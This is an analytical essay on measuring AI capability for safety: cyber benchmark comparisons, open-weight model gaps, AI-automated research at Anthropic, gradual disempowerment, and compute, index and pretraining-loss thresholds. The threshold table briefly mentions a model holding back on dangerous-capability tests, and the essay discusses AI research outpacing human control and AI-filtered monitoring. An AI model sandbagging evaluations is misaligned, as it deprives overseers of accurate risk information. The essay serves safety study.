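Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, is a harder case for the general measures. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

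Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in this skill. Some early comparisons had put it level with GPT-5.5 because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because the best models scored too close to the maximum on several benchmarks to be told apart.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on separate hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In the harder of two simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI could not include this result in its index because AISI had not published the average number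 of steps completed.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new flaws. No benchmark for this skill could still separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 organizations had reported. That number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had given organizations up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

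Other evidence is also mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

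A general score cannot show this difference between finding and exploiting flaws, and neither can a cyber index made mostly of exploitation tests. Defenders need to know which skill has improved, because a model that exploits known flaws quickly leaves them less time to install updates, while one that finds new flaws gives attackers more to exploit and defenders more to fix.

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the general trend on Anthropic's own index, and an estimated seven months ahead in cyber. The interval around the cyber estimate is so wide that the two figures may not differ, so the model's dangerous capabilities may not have moved ahead of its general ability. Anthropic's general index alone would have shown that the model was unusual and needed closer testing, but not that its most unusual skill might be hacking.

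This evidence is also less independent than it looks, because some internal benchmarks in Anthropic's index may involve cybersecurity. Only Anthropic would have seen the warning at first, since outsiders learned the score when the company announced the model.

### How far open-weight models are behind

If a general score predicted hacking ability well, open-weight models should trail the best closed models by about as much in cybersecurity as in general ability.

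Open-weight models appear to be further behind closed models in cyber than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3.

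These two estimates are not directly comparable. They concern different models, and Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, after Epoch AI had published its cyber estimate. Raschka used an index from another organization, Artificial Analysis. His figure also depends on the date, because he counts the days since the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to score as high as Kimi. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out.

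Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its earlier estimates of the general gap, as well as a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks.

| Published | Source | Ability | Gap |
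|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
| December 2026 | AISI | Cyber | About 5 months at release, counting from Mythos 5 |

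The two December results are the most useful to compare because they concern the same open-weight model, Kimi. When Kimi's weights came out, its general score matched that of a closed model released two months earlier, but its performance in AISI's simulations was comparable to that of one released about five months earlier. A forecast based on the general score would have overestimated Kimi's hacking ability. AISI does not say that Kimi would have fallen short of every closed model released between June and November, so the five-month gap is approximate.

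The difference may not be due to cybersecurity, because general indexes rely heavily on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. One of its explanations for the rest of the data is technical faults at the companies that run open models for private tests, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

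If public benchmarks halve the apparent gap, Kimi's two-month gap on the general index would become about four months on private tests, close to the five months in cybersecurity. The furniture result supports this interpretation, because open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test even though it has nothing to do with hacking. A general index made of private tests might therefore predict cyber ability better than the current ones do.

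An error in this direction is fairly safe, since people would prepare for a dangerous open-weight model a few months too early. But the gap measures only when an ability becomes available. The harm also depends on safeguards, so two models with equal scores may pose very different risks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web. AISI points out that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that its developer cannot recall it.

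### Why rising together proves little

Two scores that both increase over time will correlate even if neither helps to predict the other. The same problem arises when comparing children of different ages, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate for AI models.

Suppose a general score and a cyber score both rise by 14 points a year. Each model also lies somewhat above or below each trend, by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its two deviations have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between the scores is then:

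correlation = variance due to the trend ÷ (variance due to the trend + variance of the deviations)

If the models came out evenly over two years, the trend covers 28 points. Values spread evenly over a range have a variance equal to the range squared divided by 12, so the trend's variance is 28² ÷ 12, or about 65. The deviations have a variance of 3², or 9. The correlation is 65 ÷ (65 + 9), or 0.88.

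Here, the general score adds no information about a model's cyber capability beyond what its release date already gives. A model 5 points above the general trend is no more likely than other models to be above the cyber trend. If all the models had come out within three months, the trend would cover only 3.5 points and the correlation between general and cyber scores would be 0.10.

The wage share would correlate with cyber ability, but so would almost anything else that has grown with AI since 2023, such as the electricity use of data centers. The same objection applies to the correlation of 0.98 among Epoch's four models, and to any correlation between hazardous knowledge and training compute across several years of models.

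### A fair test

To compare the measures fairly, researchers would test whether each one predicts how far a new model is from the cyber or biology trend. They would first choose the general measures and the cyber and biology tests, and remove any cyber or biology questions from the general measures. They would then estimate all the trends using only models released before a certain date. For each later model, they would use its deviation from the general trend to predict its deviation from the cyber or biology trend, before anyone saw its results on the cyber and biology tests.

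The standard to beat is a forecast from the release date alone, which always predicts a deviation of zero. One way to score a measure is:

skill = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the measure ÷ sum of squared errors using the date alone)

A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, and a skill of 0 means the measure predicts no better than the date alone. In this invented example, deviations are in months ahead of trend, and each index predicts that the cyber deviation will equal its own.

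| New model | Index X | Index Y | Actual cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| B | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| D | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Sum of squared errors | 15 | 37 | 34 using the date alone |
| Skill | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0 |

Index X removes more than half of the squared error, while Index Y predicts slightly less accurately than release date alone. Yet both might have a correlation of 0.9 with cyber ability across models released over several years.

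Results for two real models hint at what such a test might find. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's general trend and seven months ahead in cyber. GPT-5.5 Pro was between one and two months ahead of Epoch's general trend, if that trend of 14 points a year is extended back from November 2026, and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead in cyber. In both cases, the general lead predicted the cyber lead better than assuming no cyber lead would have. But the trends were not fixed before the models came out, the general scores come from two different indexes, and a pattern across only two models could easily be due to chance.

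Epoch AI, AISI and Raschka measured deviations or gaps, but none of their studies tested whether the wage share and cognitive breadth can predict held-out models' cyber or biology results. For cybersecurity, the evidence so far slightly favors a capability index over the wage share, mainly because researchers have scored many more models on the index. For biology, the evidence does not settle the comparison.

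The small number of models is a serious obstacle. If the true correlation between general and cyber deviations were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 independent models for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Models from one company often share data and training methods, so 30 models may provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones would. Only a few models have published scores on tests of paid work such as the Remote Labor Index, which need human judges.

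Biology would be even harder to test. Researchers can score a cyber exercise automatically by checking whether the model reached its goal, but a study of how much models help people with laboratory work needs many participants for each model. A test using written questions would be affordable, but it would show only whether general measures predict hazardous knowledge.

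## Which measure better predicts automated AI research and human dependence on AI

The case for a measure based on tasks is strongest for two dangers that arise because AI does the work itself. AI could take over AI research, which might then move too fast for people to control, and whole societies could come to depend on AI for most of their work. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are different because the danger is that AI could help someone cause harm.

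A wage share for the whole economy is as poor a guide to AI research as it is to hacking, because so few people do either. If the leading companies paid 10,000 researchers and engineers $1 million each a year, their pay would be about 0.09 percent of the US wage bill. A wage share calculated within one AI company is much more informative.

### How much of its research Anthropic says AI leads

Anthropic calculated such a share for itself in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's role in AI research and development, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) presents the figures as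 a way to monitor such a slowdown.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the result.

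The grades come from a scale that Epoch AI proposed, similar to the levels for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general request while people only supervise, and at AL5 it needs no people.

In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. By August it led about 26 percent, and it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent. None of the work was fully autonomous.

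These ratings have the same weakness as other exposure ratings made by language models, and Claude was also judging its own contribution. The rise may also look more sudden than it was, because a task is counted only once AI leads it rather than collaborates on it. AI's part in many tasks may have grown steadily and reached that threshold in the same few months.

### Why a share is not a speed

Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster than people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* years, so:

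total speed = 1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program.

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 2 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

With a share of 26 percent, even an instant AI would make the whole project only 35 percent faster. Increases matter more when the share is already high, since going from 26 to 36 percent raises the maximum speedup from 1.35x to 1.56x, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from 5x to 10x. If AI leads a task but works no faster than a person, the share rises but the project gets no faster.

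As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula can also understate AI's effect if *f* covers only the work AI leads, because AI speeds up shared work too. Suppose AI leads 26 percent of the work at ten times the old speed, helps people do another 64 percent three times as fast, and doesn't affect the last 10 percent. A one-year project then takes 0.026 + 0.213 + 0.10, or about 0.34 years, which is almost three times as fast. Most of the time saved comes from the shared work, which *f* leaves out.

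### Does eight times the code mean faster research?

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. People disagree about what this means for research.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR, used a standard economic model in which research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does:

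research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code grows eightfold and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa found that output still more than doubles if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other than this formula assumes. His central estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

The estimate's weak point is its reliance on lines of code, which may be worth less than they used to be. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy, the real amount of code rises by a factor of 4.4 and research output by a factor of 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that about half the new code is also close to useless. If he is right and the code is 1.5 times as wordy, the amount of useful code rises by a factor of about 2.7 and research output by a factor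 of only 1.6.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement, according to the website Tokenfeed, and 130 of its employees estimated a fourfold gain. Self-reports are not reliable either. In METR's earlier trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Research speeds up by less than the researchers do, because they still wait for computers to run their experiments. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speedup is the researchers' speedup raised to the power 0.55. Kwa's 2.83 then becomes 1.77, and the 1.6 that follows from Rush's objections becomes about 1.3. Both are well below eight, and the gap between them depends on the quality of code that outsiders cannot inspect.

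### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research several times. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with that conclusion but criticized the argument for it. The report relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and had answer options that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that a large speedup in research could happen, and bring its own dangers, long before AI could do all of the research.

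In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

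By then METR had much better evidence. Over 11 weeks from August to October, a small team studied data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

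METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

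The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which measures breadth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that benchmark estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the data don't fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with little other change in pace once Anthropic's internal models are added, though the released models alone could be read that way.

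Outsiders cannot check the conclusion about the cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, because it might help competitors. METR disclosed the removal and described what it could. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already objected that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

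Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be for AI to double the pace of progress. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability gains 0.55 units a year, 0.3 of them from algorithms and data. To reach 1.1 units with the same growth in compute, algorithms and data would have to contribute 0.85, or 2.8 times as much.

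Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms. Researchers' speed must therefore rise by the square of the improvement, or about eightfold in this example. Her own estimate of this speedup ranges from four to nine times. She thinks a speedup of about ten times may now be needed, because easy discoveries run out sooner when people find them faster.

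A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's measure of AI-led work. By Amdahl's law, if AI left 10 percent of the work at its old speed, a tenfold speedup would require the rest to take no time, and if AI left any more, that speedup would be impossible. Researchers may be dropping slow, low-value work, AI's part in the work may have grown a lot between August and October, or AI may explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

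Cotra judges that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatically faster progress, while the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. All of them now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

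### Longer tasks, and tasks without an answer key

A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year.

The method becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly everything in the test. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those would take people instead of timing them. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Extending the scale is expensive because timing a month-long task requires someone to work on it for a month.

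Equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

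Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November 20 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks and includes METR's own index, called MCI. If MCI works like Epoch's index, it has an advantage for these tasks because it can estimate their difficulty from the models' results, without needing to know how long they take humans. It would still need tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

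In the new results, models kept improving exponentially at some work that a computer can check, but they were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

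METR estimates that progress has doubled on well-specified tasks. If judgement improves more slowly, it could hold back the rest of research.

### Testing judgement about experiments

The benchmark in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tests one part of this judgement. The model under test has to solve a given problem in AI research by deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second AI agent, the same one for every model, programs and runs the experiments, so a model can't get a better result just by being a better programmer.

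The eight tasks include choosing data to train a language model. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

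If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Leading models' multipliers have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final scores from the same runs, they found no acceleration. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models have quickly become better at reaching a good result with little computing time, while the quality of their final results has improved at the same pace as before.

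Models beat experts on TasteVal but failed METR's task of designing tests. This may be because TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score that shows at once whether an experiment helped. Choosing a problem worth solving is a different skill and has no quick feedback. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to measuring that skill by giving agents a published paper and letting them decide what to test.

A multiplier is more informative about speed than a share is, because it measures how much faster the work goes. But it covers only one kind of work, so to estimate the pace of research from it, you would also need to know how much of the research time goes to experiments.

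### Which kind of measure moved first

Tests of ability and the capability index changed before the share of AI-led work did.

| Period | What happened | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2025 | Anthropic's capability index began to rise about twice as fast | Capability index |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's tests of AI research skills were close to their maximum | Ability tests |
| From December 2025 | Compute multipliers on TasteVal began to double every 3 months | Ability test |
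| October 2025 to June 2026 | Code per contributor at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level | Output |
| February to August 2026 | The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1 to 26 percent | Task share |

This order makes sense, since AI has to be able to do a task before people hand it over, but it is weaker evidence for the ability measures than it looks. Researchers found the changes in the index and TasteVal by looking back, and nobody could have seen the TasteVal trend in December 2025 because the test came out in October 2026. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered more at first, so the early rise in the index partly reflected those causes.

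The research tests did give a warning at the time. wunan quotes a METR researcher who pointed out in November 2025 that Anthropic had little evidence left to rule out a dramatic acceleration. The company's heaviest AI users reported a median doubling of their productivity. Another commenter didn't believe that figure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

An index can show that progress has sped up, but the cause might be that a company bought more computers or hired better people. A rising share of AI-led work makes AI a more likely cause, although it can't show how much faster the research is going. The best early signal of automated research so far is an ability test. The share inside a company is most useful for explaining an acceleration once the index shows one.

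### Losing leverage as work disappears

The second danger is slower and could arise even if every AI system follows its instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies have to pay workers, whose purchases then determine what gets made. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

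Each company and government has a reason to use AI that can do its work better or more cheaply, even if all of them would prefer that everyone held back. People's wages then buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and governments get more of their income from companies that run on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. For example, the owners of AI could spend their profits on political influence and weaken the laws that protect everyone else. In the worst case, people could no longer regain control.

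Suppose a government taxes all income at 30 percent, and workers earn 60 percent of the national income. Wages then supply 60 percent of the government's revenue. If AI doubles the national income while workers' share falls to 10 percent, the government collects twice as much money but gets only a tenth of it from wages. It could then outlast a general strike that would once have cut off most of its revenue, as long as AI kept the companies running.

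The wage share is more directly relevant to this argument than cognitive breadth, because the argument is about whether anyone needs to pay people. Ledger, the reliable clerk in the earlier example, scores half as high as Polymath on the battery but can do far more paid work, so it would weaken workers' bargaining power more. It could do so before any employer bought it, since a human clerk who asks for a raise has less leverage once the employer could buy Ledger instead.

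To predict human dependence on AI, the wage share of tasks has to use base-year pay, because a share at current pay could fall just as people lost their leverage. Labor's share of national income would be a useful second check, but it would show that loss only afterward.

One objection is that power doesn't depend only on wages. Retired people have plenty of political influence without working, and Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. Citizens could own shares in AI companies or vote to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property matter only while the state upholds them, and a state that no longer needs its people has less reason to do so. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so its example is encouraging mainly for countries that build such institutions early.

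A more serious problem with the wage share is that pay doesn't reliably show who has leverage. Soldiers and police officers earn a small part of the wage bill, but a government that can't rely on them may fall. Replacing them with machines could matter more than replacing every bookkeeper in the country. A wage share used for this purpose would need to report such jobs separately.

The law could also keep people in their jobs, but Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimates suggest that it protects little work so far.

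People may keep their jobs and pay but stop making the decisions. One possible illustration is Anthropic's monitoring system, which IT之家 reports flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity for further checks each week and passes about 50 of them to a person. The people who read those 50 are still paid, but they depend on AI to decide what they see.

Individual workers can also become more dependent on AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial of programmers, more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. The refusals made the results unreliable because the programmers who refused were probably those AI helped most.

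Some dependence has nothing to do with paid work, such as relying on AI for company, for advice about children or for deciding how to vote. A wage share counts none of this. Kulveit and colleagues include culture in their argument for the same reason. Tests of social understanding and persuasion would be a better guide to this kind of dependence, so a measure of cognitive breadth would help if researchers reported those abilities separately and not only as part of a total score.

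## What each measure implies for safety thresholds

Five questions help to judge whether a measure would work well as the trigger for a safeguard or a delayed release: what would trigger it, how early it would trigger, who could do the measuring before release, how a developer could game it, and what it would miss.

| | Wage share of tasks | Ability battery | Capability index | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
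| What sets it off? | AI that can do a lot of well-paid work | Gains in weak abilities, such as memory | A model that does better on most benchmarks | A model that can carry out the steps of one kind of harm |
| How early? | Often late, since paid work needs reliability | Years early or far too late, depending on the danger | Months early, if people set it low enough | Shortly before the danger, or at the same time |
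| Who can read it before release? | The developer, but only through tests of paid work, as there are no usage data yet | Anyone with access to the model | The developer and any outsiders it lets in | The same people, with help from specialists |
| How could a developer game it? | Use strict rules for what counts as doing a task | Leave one ability undeveloped | Test the model with little time to think | Test it badly, or fail to notice that it is holding back |
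| What does it miss? | Crime, unpaid work and small occupations | Programming, and skill beyond a well-educated adult's | Skills its benchmarks don't cover | Dangers nobody has listed |

A safety threshold gives companies a reason to make a model look weak, even if they want it to look strong when they advertise benchmark results. This is easy to do on a cognitive battery, where a developer could keep a model's score 10 points lower by giving it no long-term memory while continuing to improve its hacking ability. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. A threshold set at full breadth would therefore be reached too late.

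Who measures capability matters because companies use their best models before anyone else sees them. In December 2026, Anthropic published index scores for several unreleased models. The strongest scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points more than its best public model, Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心. Scores on Anthropic's index have recently risen by roughly 29 points a year, so outsiders who test only public models are almost three months behind.

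### How low to set an index

An index score can be used to warn of a danger only if someone knows roughly which score goes with it, and finding that out takes direct tests. OpenAI's models provide a rough example. Epoch AI gives o3, from April 2025, a score of 147, and OpenAI found that it did not reach the High level for cybersecurity. GPT-5.4, which has a score of 156, was the first general-purpose model that OpenAI released with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For OpenAI's models, the score that went with High cyber capability was probably between 147 and 156.

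The trigger has to be lower than the danger score, to leave time to act:

trigger = danger score − (points gained per month × months needed) − margin of error

Suppose the danger appears at a score of 156, the best score rises by 14 points a year, a safeguard takes six months to build, and scores may be off by 3 points. The trigger should then be 156 − 7 − 3, or 146. If progress doubles to 28 points a year just after the best score reaches 146, it will reach 156 in a little over four months, and the safeguard will be almost two months late.

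o3 would also have set off a trigger at 146, about eleven months before GPT-5.4 came out. Stopping o3's release would have held back a model that OpenAI had cleared in its own tests, whereas only starting work on cyber safeguards and better cyber tests would have been useful and inexpensive. An index is therefore better suited to deciding when to test and prepare than what to ban.

### What the law counts

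Current laws mostly rely on simpler measures. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the models and reducing the risks. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The benchmark criterion is the closest the Act comes to a capability index, but the annex doesn't specify an index or a score.

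California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 operations, as 机器之心 notes.

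A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Compute gives the earliest warning because a developer has to plan its computing before the model exists, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's figures count everything that California's SB 53 counts, those models are not frontier models under that law. One larger model could still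 make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law's reporting rules for each new frontier model would not apply to the others.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. This tenfold cut would help for about two years if better methods reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10^25 operations today would need only 10^25 in two years. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one model, even if it set no limit on the speed of its own research.

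Training size can also make a model look more advanced than it is. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had warned that rules would become more complex as developers found other ways to improve capability. It recommended more transparency and oversight of new technical bottlenecks.

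Reach shows how many people a fault could affect, and revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but neither indicates much about what a model can do. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers, and a new company with rich investors could train a dangerous model before it earned $500 million.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids one weakness of compute because it measures what training achieved, regardless of the resources used. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4, or about 1.15.

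Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e^loss. Here the perplexity is about 3.2, so each prediction is as uncertain as a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, disclosed OpenAI's loss figures, data that companies usually keep secret. It proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until people had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks and may signal abilities that nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model may learn to act in risky ways.

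He also named four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). Loss is hard to compare between companies, has no direct link to tests that people can act on, misses progress made after pretraining, and has an unknown lower limit.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at the loss of 13 OpenAI models, which the company had measured on part of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. That multiple ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

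This might mean that AI had started to speed up AI research, but a commenter offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). The commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The flat part of the curve supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had little test data.

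Capability indexes did not start improving faster when the loss did. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use long answers. A model that gets better at reasoning at length can score much higher on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changes. The balance between this skill and predicting text, which loss measures, has shifted over time at OpenAI.

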